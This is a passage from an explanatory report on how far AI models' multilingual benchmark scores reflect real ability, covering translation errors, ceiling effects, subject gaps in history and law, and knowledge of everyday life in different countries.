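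The corrections may have hidden part of the real gap, though. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether models could now solve it. If they couldn't, the team repeated the process or reworded the original question. The team could therefore have mistaken a difficulty that all the models shared in Telugu for a translation error.

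On harder tasks, a larger gap remains after accounting for translation and grading errors. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) examines why Claude 4.7 did worse on agent tasks in ten other languages than in English. It attributes 34.5 percent of the gap to faulty translations, 10.1 percent to faulty grading and 55.4 percent to the model.

### Translations that make a test easier

A translation can also help the model. In some tests, the model must work out which of two nouns a later word refers to. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so the pronoun's gender reveals the answer. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports such leaks in existing translations of one of these tests.

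Testing models on AI translations can make the gap between languages look smaller than it is. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in English, in a human translation and in an AI translation. On a reading test in Tamil, the models scored 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the AI translation. On a test of logical inference in Vietnamese, they scored 14.4 points lower with the human translation and 5.0 points lower with the AI translation. This is probably because AI translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for models than sentences a person would write. Tamil speakers do not write that way, so a test that uses AI translations misses some of the difficulty models have with real users.

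Singh and colleagues saw something similar in Yoruba, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine-translated questions than on human translations. This matters for Global-MMLU, where professionals translated or edited the questions in 14 languages, volunteers edited some of the questions in 11 more, and the other 16 languages have only the output of Google Translate. Anthropic's table covers exactly the 14 languages with professional translations, so machine translation does not raise Fable's score in Yoruba. It may well raise an average across all 42 languages, like the one in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.

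Professional translations can be poor. OpenAI commissioned translations of the exam into 14 languages, called MMMLU, and Global-MMLU uses ten of them. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), Hindi speakers on the research team found MMMLU's Hindi archaic and sometimes ungrammatical. They compared three versions of 50 questions without knowing which was which. A new AI translation won 45 percent of the votes, an AI-edited version of the professional translation won 38 percent, and the unedited professional translation won 17 percent. Global-MMLU uses a different Hindi translation, so this criticism doesn't apply to the Hindi row in Anthropic's table.

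On MMLU itself, better translations seem to raise scores only modestly. *Recovered in Translation* compared its own AI translations with existing ones in seven languages, including Ukrainian, Greek and Turkish, and mid-sized models scored 0.94 points higher on average with the new versions. That is small compared with the large gaps of 2024, but about the size of the gaps that remain for Fable.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

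A multiple-choice exam includes the correct answer among the options. A model with only a vague memory of a fact can often recognise it, and guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. A tenant who asks in Swahili whether the landlord can raise the rent provides no options and expects several paragraphs of clear Swahili in reply. Models generally write low-resource languages less well than they understand them, and an exam that scores only the chosen letter does not measure how well they write.

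Results on ECLeKTic, a test without answer options, suggest that a larger gap remains. The test measures whether a model can answer a question in one language about a fact documented in another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports significant gaps between languages for every model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lack of answer options may explain only part of these gaps, because ECLeKTic also uses facts that are harder to find in other languages. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also at least a year older than Fable.

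Hiring people to grade thousands of open answers in languages such as Odia or Hausa is expensive, so researchers often use another AI model. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Microsoft Research India, warns that AI graders often disagree with human ones, particularly in low-resource languages and where the right answer depends on the culture. One study it cites, *PARIKSHA*, by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, collected 90,000 human and 30,000 AI judgements of answers in ten Indian languages.

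Thellmann and colleagues' work on translation errors shows how uneven an AI grader can be across languages. Professional translators and several AI models marked the errors in 225 translated questions, 25 in each of nine languages. GPT-5.2 came closest to the professionals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its scores averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. The scores for individual languages are rough because each is based on only 25 questions and one translator. Marking translation errors is also a different task from grading a chat answer, though both require a good sense of what is correct in the language.

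A grader with poor Hausa may miss the tested model's mistakes, and the gap would then disappear from the results without shrinking for users. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade in any language, but most of what users ask is closer to open questions, which are hard to grade in the languages where the results matter most.

### Scores near the ceiling

Two people of very different ability can both get nearly everything right on an easy test. Suppose a model correctly answers all the easy questions on an exam, which make up 90 percent of it, in both English and Yoruba. Of the hard questions, it solves half in English and a third in Yoruba. It will score 95 percent in English and 93.3 percent in Yoruba, so its Yoruba score is 98 percent of its English score. But someone who asks it only hard questions will get a third fewer correct answers in Yoruba than in English.

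*XLGoBench* (2026) shows that a test can be too easy to reveal a gap between languages. It consists of algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, whose difficulty researchers can adjust. On the simplest versions, models scored close to 100 percent in every language, and gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty. A test can also be too hard to show a gap, as PluraMath was for most models.

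OpenAI has called MMMLU saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the exam no longer separates them well. When a model misses only a few percent of the questions, a handful of bad translations can account for much of the difference between two languages. If two languages differ by one point on such an exam, the gap could therefore be larger on harder work, or it could come entirely from translation errors, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

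### Languages and tasks with few tests

Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. Of these languages, 36 percent appear in only one benchmark, so their results can't be checked against another. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three.

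Most tests for the languages with the least data involve translation or sorting texts, for example as positive or negative. Coding, safety and following instructions each account for about 1 percent of these tests. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has tested its model in such a language without knowing whether the model can follow an instruction in it.

The audit is incomplete. It cannot have included ChiKhaPo, whose word lists would have added thousands of languages that have little besides a vocabulary test. Including them would have made coverage look even thinner.

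Counted by dataset and language, 56 percent of the tests are translations from English. Speakers wrote another 36 percent in the language itself, and the rest are partly adapted. The benchmarks that cover the most languages rely most on translation, while those best grounded in local life cover few languages. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, is a community-driven evaluation of the second kind, in 11 Indian languages. Such a test takes far more work per language than a translated exam, and without a common set of questions, its results can't be compared directly with results in English.

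Developers rarely use the tests that do exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35 percent reported no multilingual results. Only four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported safety tests in languages other than English. Almost none used native-written tests such as MILU, which covers Indian languages.

### What a high score does establish

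Near-equal scores on a translated exam are still an achievement. To score as well as it does, Fable must understand formal written Yoruba well and be able to apply in Yoruba what it learned largely from English. GPT-3.5 Turbo could do very little of either.

Translated exams are also more useful for comparing models than for comparing languages. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse than Fable on the same Yoruba questions, with the same mistranslations, so bad translation cannot easily explain the difference. Thellmann and colleagues estimated how eight models would have scored without translation errors. The estimated scores were roughly 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the ranking stayed almost the same.

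Models may also score highly because they saw the questions during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven recent models by rewording each question nine times and checking whether the models did better with the original wording. They found such signs in 1.7 percent of the combinations of model and language for Global-MMLU, and in 45.5 percent for MGSM, the mathematics test on which GPT-5's gap almost vanished. Memorised problems may therefore have contributed to the near-perfect scores on MGSM. The method works less well in low-resource languages, because the AI model that rewords the questions is also weaker in them, so the low figure for Global-MMLU is stronger evidence against memorisation in French than in Yoruba.

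A relative score of 99 percent is good evidence that a model can understand and answer academic questions in a language. It is weak evidence of how well the model writes in that language, and almost no evidence of what it knows about the places where people speak it.

### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket adopted the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Outlook Business reported in *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. One commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", aims to make sure that AI systems are effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". This goal covers more than translated exams, since a model could pass every exam in a language and still fail in a clinic or a courtroom.

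In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the promise to test models in many languages as the first of its kind and describe it as clear but nonbinding. A company that does little to keep the promise therefore faces no penalty under the commitments.

Follow-up has been limited so far. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, cited the commitments in a brief on testing for dangerous capabilities in many languages. The brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), acknowledges that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. It deals with help for weapons-making and cyberattacks, a much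 narrower subject than whether a model gives a Hausa speaker good advice.

The scores for individual languages that Anthropic now publishes still come from the translated American exam.

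## Which humanities, social science and professional subjects fall behind, and why?

No subject comes last on every test. The same model can do worse in history than in science on one exam and better on another, because exams differ in how much calculation they require and how many of their questions are about one particular place. Results from 2024 to late 2026 suggest that the place a question is about affects scores more than its subject does. Models do very well on famous facts, including those about distant countries. They do worse on facts recorded mainly in local sources, and somewhat worse on rules that differ between countries. Questions about such facts and rules are common in history, law and the arts but rare in physics, so models often appear weak in those three subjects.

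A ranking of subjects can be misleading, as the results of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, show. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages, taken from local exams set by schools, universities, professional bodies and licensing offices in 52 countries. GPT-4o answered a sample of about 22,600 questions twice, once after seeing five example questions and once with no examples but an instruction to think step by step.

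| Subject group | Percent correct, five examples | Percent correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, fishing and marine licences | 82.1 | 81.1 |
| Humanities, social sciences and general knowledge | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| Business and health studies | 76.8 | 80.4 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 74.2 | 78.6 |
| Professional certification | 70.1 | 73.8 |

When given examples but not told to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored almost five points higher in the humanities than in science, where mathematics and chemistry lowered the average. Adding that instruction cut the lead to 1.3 points, probably because step-by-step reasoning helps with calculations but not with recalling a date. Many later models reason before answering without being told to, so mathematics is less likely to be their weakest subject.

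Professional exams had the lowest average score in both runs, but scores varied widely between countries. With five examples, GPT-4o scored 46.4 percent on professional exams in Korean and 91.6 percent in the humanities. In Greek, the scores were 58.6 and 84.7 percent. In Italian and Bengali, it did better on the professional exams. The professions tested and the difficulty of the exams vary by country, so these figures don't show that models serve nurses or accountants badly in general.

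### Exams and experts from India

*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite order of subjects, with open models doing worse in the arts and humanities, the social sciences, and law and governance than in science and engineering. It has 79,617 questions in English and ten Indian languages, mostly from Indian competitive exams for jobs such as those in the civil service, the police and the railways. One question asks what kind of sound vibrations a sitar produces, and another asks how much money small farmers receive under a national scheme. GPT-4o did best of more than 40 models, averaging 74.7 percent, with scores ranging from 81.8 percent in English to 70.1 percent in Odia.

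The size of the gap between subjects is hard to judge because most of the models built for a single Indian language scored between 22 and 33 percent in every subject. Guessing gives 25 percent, so their subject scores are mostly noise. The best Hindi model scored 41.3 percent in science, 39.6 percent in law and governance, and 35.7 percent in the arts and humanities.

The content of the exams may explain why MILU and INCLUDE disagree. Science questions in a police recruitment exam often test school knowledge that is the same everywhere, while arts questions may cover the festivals or literature of one Indian state. INCLUDE's humanities group also contains questions on world history and general knowledge, which models answer well, and its science group contains harder mathematics.

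MILU also tests local knowledge less than it appears to. Where a language had fewer than 100 questions in a subject, Verma and colleagues added questions that GPT-4o translated from the English set. These translations make up less than 1 percent of the Hindi questions but 83 percent of the Punjabi ones. The Punjabi part of MILU therefore mostly tests knowledge about India as a whole, in translated Punjabi.

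OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian culture with 2,278 questions and no answer options. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They cover ten areas, including history, law and ethics, literature, religion and food. The 261 Indian experts who worked on it include a chess grandmaster, a Tamil poet and a professor of architecture who specialises in the temples of Odisha.

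For each question, an expert writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each item. An AI model then grades the answer against the rubric. Suppose the rubric for a question about a temple gives five points for identifying the style, three for explaining the purpose of a hall and two for naming the dynasty that built it. An answer that gets the style and dynasty right but doesn't explain the hall scores seven out of ten. This method can mark down a fluent answer that misses the local point, but it depends on how well the AI grader knows the language.

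IndQA is much less useful for judging how weak models are. OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of them failed, which lowers those models' scores. OpenAI reported that its models had improved greatly over two years but still had "substantial room for improvement". It also acknowledged that the filter could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. The experts wrote different questions for each language, so OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages, and the same caution applies to comparing scores across subjects.

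### World history and national history

History allows a fairer comparison because many countries test students on both national and world history. Romanou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results on the two kinds of exam, using 11,148 questions from INCLUDE. GPT-4o did better in world history in every language that had both kinds, except Telugu. A general weakness in history can't explain this difference, though the national history exams may have asked for finer detail.

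AI chat models were generally poor at history in 2024. That year, researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta with questions from Seshat, a databank about past societies. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, the models got between 33.6 and 46 percent right, better than guessing but well below expert level.

Two years later, models did far better on a school exam. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, August 2026) reports how eight models did on the history paper of the matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. The three exams, from 2023 to 2025, contained 112 short-answer questions, many with maps, photographs or historical texts, and a choice of essay topics. Each model answered everything three times, and an experienced matura examiner checked the marking against the official scheme.

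Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while Polish students averaged 44.1 percent. Every model, including GPT-4o, ranked at or above the 94th percentile of students. The exam papers and answers are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

On the short-answer questions, six of the eight models still did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 points. Grok 4 scored 97.6 percent on world history and 91.7 percent on Polish history. The two best models showed almost no gap. The strongest models seem to have nearly caught up on Polish history, as with Yoruba on translated exams, but a school exam may be too easy to show what they still don't know about Poland.

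Trzoss and colleagues conclude that on the hardest questions the models lacked historical reasoning more than facts. One question gave two extracts from a chronicle and asked which described later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong every time, because they compared what the extracts described and did not take into account who had written them and in what circumstances. In other answers, the models identified the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period, particularly in questions about communist Poland.

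*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared AI models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on a test based on the Chinese imperial examination. Some of the historians worked from memory and others used reference works. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning and at writing the kind of policy essays the examination required, but they were far behind the historians with reference works at explaining terms and answering factual questions.

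Access to books obviously helps with questions of fact, but the difference between the exams probably matters too. The matura gives students sources to interpret, and most of the facts it requires are in any Polish textbook. The vocabulary of imperial Chinese administration is much more obscure, so a model that writes a convincing essay on a reign may still get a minor official's title wrong.

### Law, philosophy and business in English

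Language matters less in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test written in English and based largely on British and American sources. Its 6,000 questions were produced by GPT-5 from authoritative publications and cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. For example, models have to name the person who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, a puzzle about the nature of knowledge, and the Arkansas county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 court case. They have to answer without searching the web, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

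The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Partial answers and questions a model declines to answer count as zero. A model with 50 percent right, 30 percent wrong and 20 percent unanswered scores 20. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. It came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science.

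A year later, models answered far more questions correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an update from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm where Jackson and colleagues work, dropped the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68 percent, compared with a best of 39 percent in 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 because it gets about 22 percent of the questions wrong, although models are instructed to say so when they can't answer.

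AA-Omniscience is useful for choosing a model for a field, but not for judging which field is hardest. Artificial Analysis colours each field's results from red for the worst model to green for the best, so a model can be green in law even if every model does worse in law than in health. The law questions also come largely from English-speaking countries, so a lead in law is weak evidence of how well a model knows the law of Senegal or Vietnam.

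### Facts that few people have written down

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models are weak in local history, law and culture. The best supported is that the relevant facts are rare in training text. There is some evidence that differences in laws and institutions between countries cause additional errors. It is plausible that training on tasks with checkable answers favours the sciences, but the evidence is circumstantial. Disputed marking certainly distorts scores, though it can raise them as well as lower them.

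The best recent evidence comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor to INCLUDE with more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The questions cover 29 subjects, including about 21,000 questions in history, 15,000 in law, 10,000 in literature and 5,000 in philosophy. *INCLUDE-2.0* reports accuracy by kind of knowledge instead of by subject, so it doesn't show how literature compares with philosophy, but this breakdown is more useful for finding causes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions in their original languages, averaged across languages.

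| Kind of knowledge | Examples | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely documented facts about a place | Capitals, major wars | 86.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Knowledge that is the same everywhere | Mathematics, anatomy | 81.1 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Answers that depend on the country | Speed limits, voting ages | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Facts recorded mainly in local sources | Folk customs, minor historical figures | 75.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 |

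All three models did best on famous facts about particular places, even better than on mathematics and science, so a question isn't hard merely because it concerns Peru or Kazakhstan. But scores were 11 to 16 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources. Every open model that Romanou and colleagues tested had the same drop.

When GPT-5.5 translated the questions about local facts into English, Gemini's score fell from 75.2 to 63.3 percent and Claude's from 67.0 to 60.8 percent. Asking about a regional custom in English may therefore produce a worse answer. This suggests that models don't fully carry over to English what they learned from local text, but the translation could also be responsible, since translating a local term can remove the clue needed to answer the question. Most open models did better with the English versions, as expected of models that know the original languages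 less well.

Some facts may be missing from the models altogether. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions about particular places on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6 percent of the total, but 34 percent of the questions from Ghana, 30 percent of those from Nigeria and 25 percent of those from Ethiopia. Most of the 23 were open models, some very small, so GPT-5.5 or Gemini may well answer some of these questions correctly. Each country's questions also come from different exams, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare countries.

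Errors in the data may account for some of the missing facts. On about half of these questions from Ghana, the models did significantly worse than guessing. They must have tended to choose the same option marked wrong, which could reflect a shared misconception or a faulty answer key. The Galician results also look suspicious. The best model got only 31.7 percent of 350 questions right, although it averages almost 80 percent across all languages and Galician is closely related to Portuguese. Faulty questions or answer keys seem more likely than a real weakness in Galician.

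Another weakness is that GPT-5.5 labelled each fact by whether major English reference works would contain it, and nobody counted how often the fact appears in the training text. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched those of two people about 80 percent of the time. Facts known mainly from local sources may also be harder for other reasons, such as coming from exams for specialists.

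*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of work on rare facts, reports that models give false answers more often about facts that appear less often in the training data. Later training on more common text can erase the little that a model learned about a rare fact. Pretraining also rewards likely guesses. If a model has barely seen a particular person's name and that person was born in 18th-century France, it does better on average by predicting "peasant" than by predicting a more specific answer.

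Later stages can suppress rare facts that the model did learn. Post-training may teach it to give vague or generic answers to obscure questions, because raters penalise mistakes. Chat products also usually discard the least likely next tokens when generating text, and the correct but unusual name may be among them. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the training text.

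Undigitised sources are an extreme case of rarity, since a parish register that exists only on paper cannot influence a model at all. Badhe and colleagues argue that models do worse on the history of regions that digitised their records late or unevenly. This fits the results from Ghana and Nigeria, but the exam results don't show whether a fact is missing from the web or just rare there. To test the argument directly, researchers could digitise an archive, add it to the training text of one of two otherwise identical models, and compare their answers.

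### Rules that change at the border

In INCLUDE-2.0, the three models in the table scored seven to ten points lower on questions whose answers depend on the country than on famous facts about a place, but only one to three points lower than on universal knowledge. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did considerably worse, scoring 64.8 percent on questions that depend on the country, 72.1 percent on universal knowledge and 79.4 percent on famous facts.

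These figures probably understate the risk that a model will apply the wrong country's rules, because the instructions specified the country each question came from. Real users often leave out the country, and Wang and Suresh found that models then tend to infer it from the language.

Romanou and colleagues' English translations are a rough test of whether English leads models to apply foreign rules even when it is clear which country is meant. The translations lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.2 points on questions that depend on the country but by only one point on universal knowledge, as one would expect if the English wording led it to use other countries' rules. Gemini's results are weaker evidence. It lost 8.0 points on country-dependent questions but also 5.6 points on universal knowledge, so most of its loss may have had nothing to do with law. GPT-5.5 lost 4.6 and 2.7 points respectively.

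The category also mixes questions of law with historical interpretations and religious or political positions that differ between school systems. A cleaner test would use only questions of law and record whether the wrong answers models choose are the law somewhere else. If a model asked about Kenya regularly picked the British rule, confusion between countries would be the obvious explanation.

Badhe and colleagues note that models can do well on standard bar exams but often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedures and rarely cited cases. Confusion between countries can't fully explain this, since every legal system has many rules that few people write about. A small country's law is both different from American law and rare in the training text, and current exam results don't show which of the two hurts performance more.

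### Tasks that a computer can mark

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. No program can reliably mark an essay on why Poland declined in the 17th century, so one would expect models to improve faster in mathematics than in history or philosophy.

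The distribution of research fits this idea. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 28 academic disciplines and rated each from 0 to 3 by how many studies had introduced resources for reasoning models in that field. For development resources, such as training data and methods, the physical sciences and engineering averaged 2.36, and the social sciences and humanities averaged 1.94. For evaluation resources, the averages were 2.32 and 1.60. The survey found no dedicated reasoning model for archaeology and history, or for the study of cultures and the arts. In chemistry, by contrast, researchers have trained a model to plan the synthesis of compounds, using rewards that a program can verify.

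However, these ratings count papers about specialised research tools and don't measure how well a general chat model answers a question about the Ottoman Empire. GPT-4o's results on INCLUDE are more relevant. Prompting it to think step by step raised its score by 4.4 points in science but by only 0.9 points in the humanities. This suggests that training that mainly improves reasoning should also help less in the humanities, but the experiment changed only the instructions, so it didn't test the effect of training.

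Some results fit the theory poorly. In INCLUDE-2.0, the models of 2026 did better on famous facts about a place than on universal knowledge, whereas the reverse might be expected if rewards for checkable tasks had tilted them strongly towards science. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Romanou and colleagues ran the GPT models at a low reasoning setting, which probably lowered their marks more in mathematics than in history. The Polish results also fit poorly, because most of the models received nearly full marks for essays that no program could reliably have checked.

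The theory also combines two claims. Training on mathematics may do little for a model's performance in history, or it may make that performance worse by displacing what the model learned earlier. Only the second would mean that gains in science cause losses in the humanities. To find out which is true, a developer would have to give some copies of a pretrained model extra training on checkable tasks, then test all the copies, including those without the extra training, on the same history, law and philosophy questions. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the theory remains a conjecture.

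### Questions without one right answer

Historians disagree about causes, and critics about what a poem means, but a multiple-choice exam allows only one answer. INCLUDE-2.0 contains questions on disputed events and on religious and political positions, and Romanou and colleagues warn that scoring against a fixed answer rewards one authority's view and penalises minority or contested ones. A model can therefore lose marks for an answer that many scholars would accept. None of the tests described here measures how often this happens. To find out, historians from several countries could mark the same answers without seeing the official key.

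The Polish exam shows that marking can also hide a weakness. Some essay topics stated a claim that students were supposed to reject or accept only in part, for example that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the 17th century. The models often agreed with the claim anyway. GPT-5.4 argued for it in two thirds of these essays, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly argued against it in more than three quarters. Essays that took the wrong position averaged 14.68 points out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that took the right one.

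## How much do models know about everyday life in different places?

School exams cover little of what people learn just by living somewhere, such as what children eat at break or what to serve on a holiday. The strongest models of 2026 answer most multiple-choice questions on such matters correctly, even in many languages with little text online. Older and smaller models are much less accurate about some places than others, and there are a few languages in which every model still does poorly. Strong models usually answer questions about a society better in its own language, but weak models often do better in English when that language is low-resource.

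### Questions from residents

Few people write down the details of everyday life, so for *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected them from people in 16 countries and regions. At least two people from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team removed questions that made sense in only one place and kept 500, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. For each place, five people answered each question in their own language, giving up to three short answers. A model's answer counted as correct if it contained any of these.

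The most often quoted scores from this test, 79 percent for the United States and 12 percent for Ethiopia, are averages across 16 models, some of them small. The questions about the United States were in English, while those about Ethiopia were in Amharic. GPT-3.5 got 3.7 percent of the Ethiopian questions right in Amharic but 40.0 percent in English. The 12 percent therefore reflects the models' poor Amharic at least as much as their ignorance of Ethiopia.

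GPT-4's results, in percent correct, show how much the language and format of the questions matter.

| Place (local language) | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.3 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 81.0 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Spain (Spanish) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 92.0 |
| China (Chinese) | 77.3 | 70.9 | 93.7 |
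| Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani) | 62.1 | 64.6 | 86.6 |
| North Korea (Korean) | 49.3 | 46.6 | 78.6 |
| Assam, India (Assamese) | 49.1 | 54.1 | 71.8 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 45.9 | 37.7 | 76.4 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 25.9 | 46.0 | 66.5 |

GPT-4 knew less about everyday life in Ethiopia than in the United States, but much of the gap in its scores came from language and format. The gap was 57 points when the Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, 37 when both sets were in English, and 27 when the model had four options to choose from. The multiple-choice version was also easier because it left out questions that had no typical answer.

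The scoring also affected the comparison. Americans supplied an average of 4.4 different answers per question and Ethiopians only 2.6, so a model had more ways to be right about the United States. The scoring program also rejected many good answers. When people from each place reviewed 120 of GPT-4's answers that the program had marked wrong, they accepted about 67 percent of those about the United States and 28 percent of those about Ethiopia, counting partly suitable answers as half. If those samples are typical, GPT-4's real scores were about 94 and 47 percent, which still leaves a gap of about 48 points.

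In the test by Myung and colleagues, GPT-4's four lowest multiple-choice scores were for Ethiopia, Assam, Northern Nigeria and North Korea, all of which are poor. Among the other places, scores did not closely follow income. GPT-4 did as well on China as on the United States, and as well on Mexico as on South Korea, which is much richer. These comparisons are rough because the study did not group countries by income. The amount that people write online about a place is a more likely explanation than income, though the test did not measure it.

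Many of GPT-4's wrong answers were stereotypes. It answered most questions about Ethiopian food with injera, the national flatbread, and reviewers called 48 percent of the Ethiopian answers they checked stereotypical. For the most popular sports tournament in Assam, it gave a nonexistent "Bihu Tournament", named after a local festival. It also gave answers that fit other countries, such as South Korean answers to questions about North Korea and pumpkin pie as a Halloween food in Greece, where few people celebrate the holiday. Models generally did worse on food and holidays than on work and education, perhaps because offices and schools differ less between countries.

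### Harder questions and newer models

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Every question is in English, so a model's weakness in other languages doesn't affect the comparison between places. People wrote the questions from their own experience, then revised them to make them harder for an AI model. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, still got 89.6 percent right in multiple-choice form, close to the human score of 92.4 percent.

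However, the multiple-choice format made the answers easy to guess. Chiu and colleagues found that a program could score 40 percent without reading the questions, by picking the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. o1 scored 61.4 percent on a harder version, in which a model had to judge each of the four options true or false and earned credit only if it got all four right.

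Models averaged 57.9 percent on the harder questions about North America, 51.5 percent on South Asia, 41.5 percent on both South America and Eastern Europe, and 37.8 percent on the Middle East. Weakness in a local language can't explain these differences, but the choice of questions might. For example, 39 percent of the questions Italians wrote were about food, while Israelis wrote more about religion. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models did well on South Asia partly because AI companies hire many Indians to rate and write answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

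*Global PIQA* (2025), since updated with models from 2026, covers far more languages. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to it. For one half, native speakers wrote 100 two-choice questions in each of 136 language varieties. About 60 percent of these questions involve local food, customs or other culture-specific topics. The other half has 103 four-choice questions about everyday physical situations, translated into 131 varieties. These require common sense but as little local knowledge as possible.

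Some leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over 90 percent on both halves. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model tested, averaged 84.9 percent on the locally written questions and 82.4 percent on the translated ones. On the translated half, it scored 88.1 percent in European languages but only 60.5 percent in Sub-Saharan African languages. These questions need little local knowledge, so the gap is mostly due to language.

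The table gives the best score any model reached in each of six African languages, none of which appears in Anthropic's table of exam scores.

| Language | Translated questions (guessing gives 25) | Locally written questions (guessing gives 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Isoko | 60 | 96 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 |
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 |

In Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, even the best model was only slightly better than guessing on the translated half, so it can hardly have understood the questions. By contrast, the models understood Lingala and Plateau Malagasy well but often got questions about local life wrong. Their lower scores on the local questions may be partly due to harder questions, since each group of authors wrote its own set. With only 100 questions, chance can also move a score by about nine points in either direction.

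### The language to ask in

On average, the models that Myung and colleagues tested did better in the local language when it was well resourced, as Spanish and Chinese are, and better in English when it was not. The best models already differed from this pattern in 2024. Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language for 13 of the 14 places where the team compared the two, all except Ethiopia. The comparison may favour the local language a little, because residents' answers had to be translated before a program could match them with a model's English answers.

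A model may understand English better than Greek but recall a fact about Greek life more easily in Greek, so raw scores don't show why it does better in one language. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing two kinds of question, each asked in English and in the local language.

Suppose a model gets these percentages right, which are invented for illustration.

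| Kind of question | English | Greek | Point gap (Greek minus English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-neutral | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| About Greece | 60 | 58 | −2 |

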